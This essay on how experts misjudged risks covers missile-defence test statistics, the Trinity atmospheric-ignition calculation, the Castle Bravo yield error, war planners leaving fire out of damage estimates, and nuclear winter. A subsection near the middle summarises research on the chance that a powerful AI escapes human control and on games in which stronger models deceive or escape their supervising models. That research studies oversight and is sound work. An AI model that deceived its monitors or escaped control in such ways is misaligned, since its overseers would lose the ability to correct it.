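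The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, wrote an internal memo about the film on 16 October 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the memo was meant to ensure the agency's leaders were "not 'surprised' by the topic" in conversation. TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’* quotes its main claim, that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". According to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reportedly upset over Netflix’s nuclear war movie ‘A House of Dynamite’*, the memo also says that the film "highlights that deterrence can fail" and so reinforces the need for missile defence. Noah Oppenheim, the screenwriter, replied that the film's portrayal is accurate.

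The two sides count different parts of the same short list of intercept attempts. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists the result of each attempt up to 2019, and the agency announced one more hit in December 2023. Together, the record and the announcement give the following totals.

| Period | Intercept tests | Hits, as the agency scores them |
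|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to October 2002 | 7 | 5 |
| December 2002 to July 2013 | 9 | 3 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 12 |

The memo's 100% covers the last four tests. The agency's own scoring of all twenty gives 60%, but critics usually quote 55%, because they count one of the hits as a failure. In that test, in 2006, the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* quotes the Pentagon's chief weapons tester at the time, who scored it "a hit, but not a kill". (The agency's 2021 summary claims 12 hits in 19 attempts, but its table lists eight failures, which leaves 11. It may have counted a 2019 test twice, since two interceptors took part.)

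The agency has a reasonable case for setting the early tests aside. Engineers fix faults as they find them, and *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) shows that the first seven tests used prototype kill vehicles. But the prototypes hit more often than the interceptors that came after them, and the four recent tests are very few. An interceptor that worked 55% of the time would hit four times in a row in about one of every eleven sets of four tests. The recent results suggest that the system has improved, but they can't show that it is close to perfect.

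A hit rate in tests also depends on how hard the tests are. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the programme, compares the tests to T-ball practice for major league baseball. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025), she writes that no test has included countermeasures that would really challenge the system. An attacker could, for example, surround the warhead with lookalike decoys or jam the radar. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, is more favourable. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its assessment for the 2025 fiscal year, it reports that the system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The War Zone reported that the target in the 2023 test carried countermeasures of an undisclosed kind, though it was an intermediate-range missile, which is slower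 than one that could cross an ocean.

These judgements are closer than they sound, because DOT&E also lists the need for realistic targets among the system's top challenges and notes that enemy missiles are developing faster than the targets and models used to represent them. DOT&E's view carries some weight because it is part of the Pentagon. The critics are fewer than their many publications suggest. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025) found that no system had been shown to work against realistic intercontinental missiles, and Grego helped lead that study.

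Bigelow's scenario is unrealistic in ways that both help and hurt the defense. Grego points out that the attack is about the easiest imaginable to defend against, a single missile apparently without decoys. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What ‘A House of Dynamite’ Gets Right and Wrong About Missile Defense* (2025) says that the military would fire more than two interceptors at it. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting and they fail independently, two will both miss about 20% of the time, and four will all miss about 4% of the time.

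The assumption that interceptors fail independently is generous, however, because they share parts and a design fault could disable several at once. In three of the eight failed tests, the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. This is probably the malfunction Grego means when she says that one of the film's interceptors fails in a way that occurred in three real tests.

The agency had published its failures, so anyone could have used the department's own records to work out the odds that surprise the film's secretary of defense. The government had decided to install interceptors while it was still learning whether they worked. President George W. Bush ordered the first set installed by 2004, and in 2003, before any were in the ground, a senior Pentagon official predicted effectiveness "in the 90 percent range". The government knew about the uncertainty and accepted the risk, but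 public statements like that one made the uncertainty easy for outsiders, and perhaps some insiders, to miss.

### What each story added

*Red Alert* gave specialists a scenario they had not worked through. Accidental war was a familiar idea in 1958, but Schelling found nothing in the professional literature that followed one to the point where two governments had to negotiate a way out. He was also able to turn the novel's plot into an argument about submarines and alert levels that other strategists would take seriously.

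Ware already knew that a break-in like the one in *WarGames* was possible. The film brought the danger to the attention of the president, who could order the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to look into it and expect an answer. This is an unreliable way to warn a president, because it depends on which films he happens to see.

*A House of Dynamite* has added pressure on the agency, so far mostly over its choice of statistics. Two weeks after the memo, Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote to the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, to ask for the full test record and the data behind the 100% figure. Bigelow said in an interview reported by The Independent that in a perfect world "culture has the potential to drive policy", but there is little sign yet that her film has done so.

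The agency does plan to test more often, but DOT&E says the change began in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, before the memo. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), described the plan and a replacement interceptor due in 2030 to Congress in April 2026, but his written statement did not mention the film. Lamb and Grego (2026) repeated the old complaint that October in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, an article about the Trump administration's much larger proposed shield. They wrote that after some seventy years and more than $500 billion, the United States had yet to demonstrate that it could stop even one missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

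## The Trinity ignition calculation and the Castle Bravo test

The Missile Defense Agency and its critics had the results of twenty interceptor tests to judge by, though twenty is a small number. Before the first atomic bomb was exploded, in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, physicists had to rule out by calculation that it would ignite the atmosphere, a disaster that could happen only once, and they correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, scientists at the same laboratory badly underestimated the power of the hydrogen bomb exploded in the Castle Bravo test, and its fallout reached hundreds of people.

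### Teller's worry

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California. They were studying whether a fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, could set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a charge of heavy hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that either kind of explosion would produce heat unprecedented on Earth, which might make nuclei in the surrounding air or seawater fuse as well. If this fusion released enough energy to heat the next layer of air, the reaction would spread around the planet.

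In a study of the bomb's development, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes that some of the group did not take the danger of ignition seriously. Oppenheimer did, and told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later said that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton used the worry as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers their own laboratory. Further calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that the reaction could not sustain itself. It had looked possible only because Teller's first assumptions were so pessimistic.

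The warning had reached someone with authority, and the physicists had checked it, but their check had weaknesses. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, as Ord points out, and the physicists wanted their country to have the bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that they ever told the civilian government about the danger. In Germany, the question did reach Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, remembered that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a fission reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

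By the time of the test, the Americans were joking too. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But when James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the fireball, he first thought that "something had gone wrong" and that the atmosphere had caught fire, according to The Irish Times.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in report LA-602, which Los Alamos National Laboratory issued in August 1946, a year after the test. Their argument is probably similar to the wartime reasoning, though the earlier calculations remain unpublished.

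A fire spreads only if the burning wood heats the wood next to it faster than the heat escapes. The three physicists applied the same test to air, asking whether fusion in a newly heated region would produce more energy than the region lost.

The physicists first estimated how much energy fusion in air would release. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release much more energy when they fuse than the other common nuclei in air would. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that every collision between two nuclei causes a reaction, which gives each nucleus a target area of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so many collisions would not cause a reaction. A second,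 less pessimistic version of the calculation allowed for this.

Two other sources of energy needed checking, but neither could add much. An explosion over the sea might throw up clouds of steam, whose hydrogen nuclei could react with nitrogen, and particles from one reaction might start another. Measurements gave neutrons hitting nitrogen, for example, a target area of at most an eighth of a barn, compared with the 2 barns already assumed for nitrogen nuclei hitting each other.

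The hot region loses energy through its electrons. Particles from each reaction collide with the surrounding air, and some of their energy ends up in the electrons. An electron that swerves past a nucleus emits radiation called *bremsstrahlung*, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes from the hot region instead of heating it.

The physicists then divided the energy lost per second by the energy gained per second at each temperature, and called this ratio the *safety factor*. The reaction can spread only if the safety factor falls below 1, and it stayed above 1 at every temperature. But they found it disquieting that the safety factor drops quickly as the air gets hotter, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

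To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of about 57 metres to that temperature, because the fast particles travel a long way before they give up their energy. On the figures in LA-602, this would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of material even if all the energy went into the air, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The physicists thought that at most 1% of the energy would go into the air.

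Even a bomb that large would not be enough, because of Compton scattering. Radiation escapes directly from a small ball of hot air, but in a ball a few hundred metres across it would collide with hot electrons on its way out and take energy from them, cooling the air faster.

LA-602 still ends with doubts. Some "less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. The argument was also complex and had too little experimental evidence behind it.

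Exaggerating the danger protects against uncertain numbers, such as the target area of a nitrogen nucleus, but not against a way of burning that nobody has thought of. The physicist Percy Bridgman had made the same point that March, before the Navy's planned underwater test at Bikini Atoll. He wrote that even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in conditions so far from anything known.

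Later work has supported the answer. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore, the other US weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of about 20 million megatons.

### Three in a million

Popular accounts of this story often cite a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The number comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives her version, in which Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe proved to be greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes the number as a limit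 that Compton set in advance. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for calculating one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the wartime work, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the conditions for ignition were out of reach, so it made no sense to talk about odds. He had been a little more cautious just after the war, when Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

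It is also possible that Buck misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks she did not, because Compton never corrected her, and he would surely have wanted to if he had been wrongly accused of gambling with the future of humanity. This is reasonable but not strong evidence, since Compton died in 1962 and had little time to correct her. The number is worthless as an estimate of the danger, but if Buck did report him correctly, it shows how much risk Compton was willing to take. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths. Kent found no sign of any controversy, so Buck's readers do not seem to have minded.

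### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in a test named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017).

Lithium comes in two forms. The designers wanted the lighter one, lithium-6, because a neutron splits it into helium and tritium, and tritium fuses very easily with the heavy hydrogen in the fuel. Natural lithium contains little lithium-6, so they enriched theirs. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the enriched lithium was 40% lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. The designers assumed that the lithium-7 would take no useful part in the explosion.

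That assumption had some basis. Lithium-7 can absorb a slow neutron and become lithium-8, which takes about a second to decay, long after the explosion is over. But fusion releases very fast neutrons, which can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The tritium is the same fuel that lithium-6 provides, and the extra neutron can hit another nucleus. More than half the lithium in the bomb was therefore fuel that the designers had not counted. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6, and that later American hydrogen bombs used lithium-7 as their main ingredient.

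Ord puts the predicted yield at 5 megatons, and the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) puts it at 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States has never tested a more powerful bomb.

The explosion vaporised some ten million tons of coral, sand and water, and the wind carried the radioactive debris over inhabited islands. Scientists were trapped in their bunkers, and fallout reached ships stationed outside the calculated danger zone. The authorities evacuated more than 230 people from the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. The evacuation was slow, and villagers on Utirik were still waiting to leave on 3 March. Rongelap became uninhabitable. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of its crew died.

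*Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), estimates that about 665 islanders received too much radiation and describes Bravo as the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. The winds contributed to the harm, as did the error in the predicted yield, and forecasters had based their fallout predictions partly on a far smaller explosion on the ground in Nevada. Even a bomb of the expected size might have harmed the islanders. In May they petitioned for an end to the tests, but the United States continued testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958.

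### The reaction nobody counted

In 1954 the scientists at Los Alamos knew far more about fusion than Teller had in 1942, and they had spent much longer on the calculation. For the reactions they included, their arithmetic may have been perfect. But a reaction that is missing from the model adds nothing to the predicted yield, and checking the sums again will not reveal it. (US war planners made a similar omission when they left fire out of their damage estimates.)

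Teller's most valuable contribution was to ask whether the bomb could ignite the air, which a designer could easily have ignored because air is not part of a bomb. Fairly rough physics was enough to answer him, because the physicists could exaggerate every unknown in favor of ignition and still find that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. Nobody responsible for Bravo's yield prediction seems to have pursued the similar question of what would happen if lithium-7 reacted, so Bravo belongs mostly under "not imagined", even though everyone knew that the lithium-7 was there.

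Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo to illustrate a general problem with very small probabilities. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the chance if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

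Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that both happen is one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's figure of one in a billion, so almost all the danger comes from the possibility that the expert has made a mistake.

The mistake can be in the arithmetic, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. It can also be in the background theory, as when Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. Ord and colleagues place the Bravo mistake in a third category, the model, meaning the choice of what to include.

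Critics complain that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They recommend supporting an important conclusion with several independent arguments, so that a flaw in one does not undermine it. LA-602 partly does this. If the safety factor were wrong, the physicists could still rely on the size of the bomb required and on the Compton effect, although the same three people worked out all of these arguments.

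In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord compares the two cases, noting that the atomic scientists made two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions and got one right and one wrong. He thinks this record is far too poor to stake humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that the atmosphere had a 50% chance of catching fire. In his later study, he suggests that the chance of a major error should have been below 1% and doubts that the physicists had met that standard.

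The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists who calculated the ignition risk. Predicting a yield is harder than showing that one quantity is larger than another, and a threefold error that ruins a yield prediction may not change which quantity is larger. One reader who discussed *The Precipice* online made this objection, putting the safety margin for ignition at a factor of about ten million. LA-602 gives a smallest safety factor of only 1.6, which is below the size of the Bravo error. But that figure rests on the pessimistic assumption that every collision causes a reaction, and it applies at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air.

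*Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, a forum discussion, includes the harsher claim that the physicists "got the right answer by accident", since their model left out processes that later turned out to matter. This seems too strong, for the same reasons. Ord's claim that they could not have known how much their model left out is better supported, and LA-602 more or less admits as much.

### A Compton constant for AI

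In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (April 2025), Engels, Baek, the physicist Max Tegmark and a fourth co-author define the *Compton constant* as the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. They call the story about Compton apocryphal and give his figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the number in Buck's article.

Tegmark, whose own estimate is 90%, wants AI companies to work out this probability before they build such a system. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He hopes that if several companies calculated it, their agreement would create political pressure for common safety rules.

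Other industries work to numerical limits. US nuclear reactors, for example, must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Experts do not agree on even a rough figure for the risk from AI. The researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10–20%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another leading researcher, considers loss of control the default outcome.

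Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which one model supervises another that is trying to outwit it. They estimated how often the supervisor would succeed against a much stronger opponent, rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale that chess players use. It would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debating game and 9.4% of the time in a game about an AI escaping from a company.

They also point out that the danger from a repeated risk accumulates. If the chance of losing control is p each time, and the risk is taken every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With a 10% risk once a year, that chance falls to one half in under seven years.

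The main objection is that AI has no theory comparable to the physics that Teller and his colleagues could use. They knew which two quantities to compare and which way to exaggerate each unknown. No known law limits how well an AI system can deceive its supervisors, so someone who assumes the worst at every step, as Teller's group did, will conclude that the system escapes.

The games do not fill this gap. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are simplified, that they told the models to be deceptive, and that a model that can escape in a game might not be able to in practice. A company could still learn something by using other methods to estimate the risk and publishing its assumptions. But people could easily give a single percentage the same false authority as the three-in-a-million figure, which Compton may have made up.

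## Why nuclear war planners left fire out of their damage estimates

From the early Cold War until at least the 1990s, the officers who planned how the United States would use its nuclear weapons estimated damage almost entirely from blast. Unlike the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, who ignored lithium-7 because they thought it would do nothing useful, these officers ignored fire even though they knew it had destroyed much of Hiroshima.

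In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford historian Lynn Eden set out to explain why planners left out fire. She argued that the omission led the United States to build far more warheads than its plans required, and that few officials understood how destructive those plans were.

### Blast and heat

A nuclear explosion sends out a shock wave of compressed air. Engineers measure its strength as *overpressure*, the pressure above the normal air pressure of 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). An overpressure of about 5 psi and the accompanying winds will crush a wooden house.

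By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts had a good method for predicting blast damage. They gave each type of target a *vulnerability number*, which rated how well it would withstand blast. Government estimates of deaths also relied on blast. *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986) explains that the standard method assumed a given overpressure would kill the same share of people as it had at Hiroshima.

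This works badly for larger weapons, because blast and heat spread differently. Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield. Heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so the distance at which it delivers a given amount of energy per square centimetre grows with the square root. For a weapon 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb:

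- blast reaches 20^(1/3) ≈ 2.7 times as far and covers about 7 times the area
- heat reaches 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times as far and covers 20 times the area

Air absorbs and scatters some of the heat, especially in fog, so the real difference is smaller. But a planner who estimates a large weapon's casualties by scaling up only the blast from Hiroshima will still fail to count many of the people the weapon would burn.

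### A single weapon over Washington

Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Lefkowitz, a resident of the area, quotes her description at length in the blog post *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*. At Pentagon City, seven-tenths of a mile away, the light melts asphalt and sets the insides of buildings on fire within half a second. The overpressure there is 36 psi, roughly what the Hiroshima bomb produced directly beneath it. At Reagan National Airport, 1.6 miles from the Pentagon, the flash is more than 3,000 times brighter than a desert sun at noon, and the interiors of aircraft burst into flames.

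The separate fires then heat the air over a wide area. The hot air rises, cooler air rushes in to replace it, and the wind drives the flames through the streets. Within tens of minutes, a single mass fire covers everything within 3.5 to 4.6 miles of the Pentagon, an area of about 40 to 65 square miles, and kills everyone there, including people in basements.

Blast would destroy a much smaller area than fire. Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes Eden's general estimate that a firestorm would extend "two to five times farther than blast damage". Area grows with the square of distance, so even if fire reached only twice as far, blast would destroy only a quarter as much area, or 10 to 16 square miles of Washington. The comparison is rough because a shock wave that flattens a house may leave an office block standing. Eden also gave a much lower estimate,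 which she called very conservative, that fire would double the damage.

The physicist Zimmerman (2005), reviewing the book in *Whole World on Fire*, objected that Eden had chosen an explosion that makes blast look weak. Planners would normally set the weapon off higher up, so that the shock wave reflected from the ground reinforces the original one and flattens a larger area. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, pointed out that Zimmerman had also misdescribed her example as a 100-kiloton bomb at ground level. Harold Brode (2005), a physicist who had studied nuclear blast for decades, defended her choice in a letter also titled *Book Review on Fire*. He argued that a low explosion makes sense against the Pentagon, which has several levels underground.

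Brode accepted that a higher explosion might damage more of the city, so the gap between blast damage and fire damage would probably be narrower in an attack meant to flatten Washington. But Zimmerman also writes in the review that weapons above about 100 kilotons are useful mainly for starting fires, which is close to Eden's position.

### Organisational frames

Eden's explanation depends on what she calls an *organisational frame*, an organisation's settled way of defining and solving problems. Once an organisation has decided which problem matters, it hires experts on that problem and they collect data on it. After some years they can predict it well. Other problems then look too uncertain to work on, partly because nobody has worked on them. (AI companies that fix a list of risk categories in advance could fall into the same pattern.)

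In a review of *Whole World on Fire*, the sociologist Cunningham (2005) says that Eden traces this frame to the 1930s. American air officers had adopted a doctrine of precision bombing, which meant destroying chosen targets such as factories. They therefore needed to know what it took to wreck a particular building more than how a whole district burns.

The Second World War provided plenty of evidence about fire. The British learned from German raids that spreading fires could do far more damage than the explosives, and American bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Brode concluded from their reports that they had been told to measure blast damage, and some were annoyed that fire had made this harder. They still recorded the fire damage in detail, and their records agree with modern predictions.

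Civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock then helped design the targeting method, but no comparable fire experts took part. In the nuclear tests of the 1950s, engineers built houses in the Nevada desert to see how they would withstand blast. To keep the houses from burning, they painted them white, fitted metal blinds and pale asbestos-cement shingles, and left out gas and electricity. The tests therefore produced excellent data, but only about houses that could not easily catch fire. In an interview that Cunningham quotes, the physicist Theodore Postol complained that everything at the test sites had burned down while the analysts worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

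Eden rejects the idea of a conspiracy, and so does Brode, who took part in much of this work. Brode is hardly neutral about Eden's book, which, as he admits, relies heavily on his research. However, one letter suggests that some officials disliked the conclusion as well as the method. John Morse, a Navy captain at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote it in February 1957, and it appears in Burr (2004), *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified papers. Morse described a Pentagon study which found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all their effects. According to him, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. His letter mentions fallout but not fire, so it is only indirect evidence about why planners ignored fire.

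### The warnings of 1960

Officials had heard about fire damage from nuclear weapons well before then. In 1952 three RAND analysts working for the Air Force estimated that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm out to four miles. They briefed officials up to and including President Truman.

In 1960 a new planning staff, led by the head of the Strategic Air Command, wrote the first joint plan for nuclear war. Three senior officials objected to its damage estimates. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his fellow admirals that there would certainly be many firestorms. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had measured damage only by blast and neglected fire and fallout. Eisenhower confided that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me". Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, made a similar complaint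 through an assistant.

Gates and Eisenhower left office in January 1961, before either could do much about it. Burke had fought against putting the Strategic Air Command in charge of the plan, so his criticism may have looked like part of a quarrel between the Navy and the Air Force. In June 1961, the planning staff briefly discussed fire in a study of damage criteria but dismissed the danger, concluding that firestorms "may or may not occur".

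### Whether planners could count on fire

Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) write in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* that the military never included fire in its damage calculations because it was hard to quantify. This was a serious argument, since how far a fire spreads depends on the weather, how much fuel there is and how the blast affects that fuel. Estimating blast damage takes less information about the target.

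If a planner must guarantee that a target will be destroyed, leaving out an effect that rain might prevent is cautious. Fire also does little to a missile silo. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director in the early 1990s, put the argument most bluntly when he said that "fire is gravy".

But the same omission is reckless when officials use the estimates to decide how many weapons to build or judge how many civilians an attack would kill. By leaving out fire, the war planners made their weapons look less deadly than they were, whereas Teller's group had deliberately overstated the danger that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

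Brode and Postol also disputed that fire was so unpredictable. In 1983 Brode and Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large fire will develop quickly, despite differences in weather and civil defence. The heat starts some of these fires, and the blast starts more by overturning stoves and breaking gas pipes. Brode and Small thought planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. The planning staff's 1961 study had cited Nagasaki as a city that did not have a firestorm. Postol replied that Nagasaki was "Hiroshima in a fireplace", because it lies in a sloping valley and the fire travelled up the slope as if up a flue.

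Postol calculated that counting fire would multiply the expected deaths from megaton-size weapons in or near cities by about two to four. Even a limited attack on industry might kill two to three times as many people as the government predicted for an attack aimed at the population. He stressed that the radius of the fire was very uncertain. For a one-megaton explosion in clear weather, he drew a circle with a radius of 12 kilometres and called its outer edge "highly speculative".

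The planners were probably right that fire is harder to predict than blast, but that did not justify counting fire damage as zero, which was almost certainly too low. Zimmerman partly excuses them on the grounds that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires before the 1980s. Brode answers that early planning might have gone differently if fire had been studied as much as blast. RAND's 1952 estimate suggests that at least a rough figure was available.

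During the 1980s, the Defense Nuclear Agency paid Brode and his colleagues to develop a method for including fire in the vulnerability numbers. *Whole World on Fire*, a summary from Eden's research centre, CISAC, says that planners nearly adopted the method. Colley cancelled the research in the early 1990s. He still thought fire was unpredictable, and since it "just makes everything worse", he saw no need to measure it.

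The Pentagon seems to have become more interested in fire damage in the late 1990s, though the details were still classified when Burr wrote about them. In 2015, Frankel and colleagues still listed fire among the kinds of damage that traditional military assessments leave out.

### Nuclear winter

Burning cities also produce smoke, which could do harm far beyond the countries at war. Scientists first drew wide attention to this in 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US government, summarises the early papers. In the first, Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that if forests burned for two months after a nuclear war, the smoke would cut noon sunlight in summer to between a half and a 150th of its normal strength across half the Northern Hemisphere.

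In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues added burning cities to the calculation. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures on the northern continents fell to around −23°C. The cooling became known as *nuclear winter*. Crops would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

According to Frankel and colleagues, the idea surprised scientists at the Defense Department. The effects of nuclear explosions had surprised them before. In July 1962, a test 400 kilometres above the Pacific, named Starfish Prime, put out street lights in Honolulu and left radiation that disabled satellites. The worry that nuclear explosions might damage the ozone layer came out of a dispute about supersonic airliners.

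Nuclear winter is a better example than firestorms of a danger that nobody had imagined. Planners may have missed it partly because they had neglected fire. Since they did not calculate how much of a city would burn, they had little reason to ask where the smoke would go.

Critics of the 1983 paper said it neglected clouds, modeled inaccurately how rain would wash out the smoke, and relied on doubtful estimates of how much fuel there was. A National Research Council report in 1985 still predicted a temperature drop of 10 to 20°C after a 6,500-megaton war. The Defense Department lost interest as the Cold War ended and arsenals shrank.

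The dispute resumed in 2007 over a much smaller war, in which two countries such as India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Alan Robock and colleagues assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. Their model showed average global cooling of up to 1.25°C, with effects lasting about ten years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires themselves. They found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and that the effect on temperature was not statistically significant.

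When Reisner's group put five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere in their model, they got cooling of up to 2°C. So the two groups roughly agree about what that much soot would do to the climate, but their estimates of how much would reach the stratosphere differ more than twentyfold. Reisner's group based their fuel estimate on an American suburb, which may be a poor guide to a dense city centre.

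Congress asked for the National Academies review partly because of such contradictions. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and did not say how severe the cooling would be. It found that fire and its emissions were among the most uncertain parts of the problem. Researchers have poor data on the combustible material in cities and do not understand well how rubble burns. The committee recommended that government agencies organise systematic comparisons of models, as climate scientists already do.

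These findings give some support to the planners' old complaint that fire is hard to predict. But the United States has also spent little on studying it. Frankel and colleagues estimate that research on all the effects of nuclear weapons has made up less than 0.5% of the total cost of the nuclear weapons programme.

Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*, argue that nuclear strategies should have to account for the effects on climate and food. The charge of willful ignorance is hard to sustain for the years before 1982, when the Defense Department's scientists had not thought of nuclear winter. It is more plausible for the decades since, although a government could reasonably say that scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise.

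## The Patriot missile system's friendly-fire deaths in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has been used in several wars, whereas the planners' damage estimates have never been tested by a nuclear war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Army tests had already shown that the system could mistake one kind of flying object for another.

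### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a control station, which is a cabin on a truck where soldiers watch the screens. It normally works with other batteries under a battalion command post. When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks it and uses the way it flies to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The battery also sends out a coded signal called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If there is no reply, the system is more likely to classify the object as hostile.

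As the Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017), the battery cannot fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operators can also abort a missile in flight, but they have few other ways to influence an automatic engagement.

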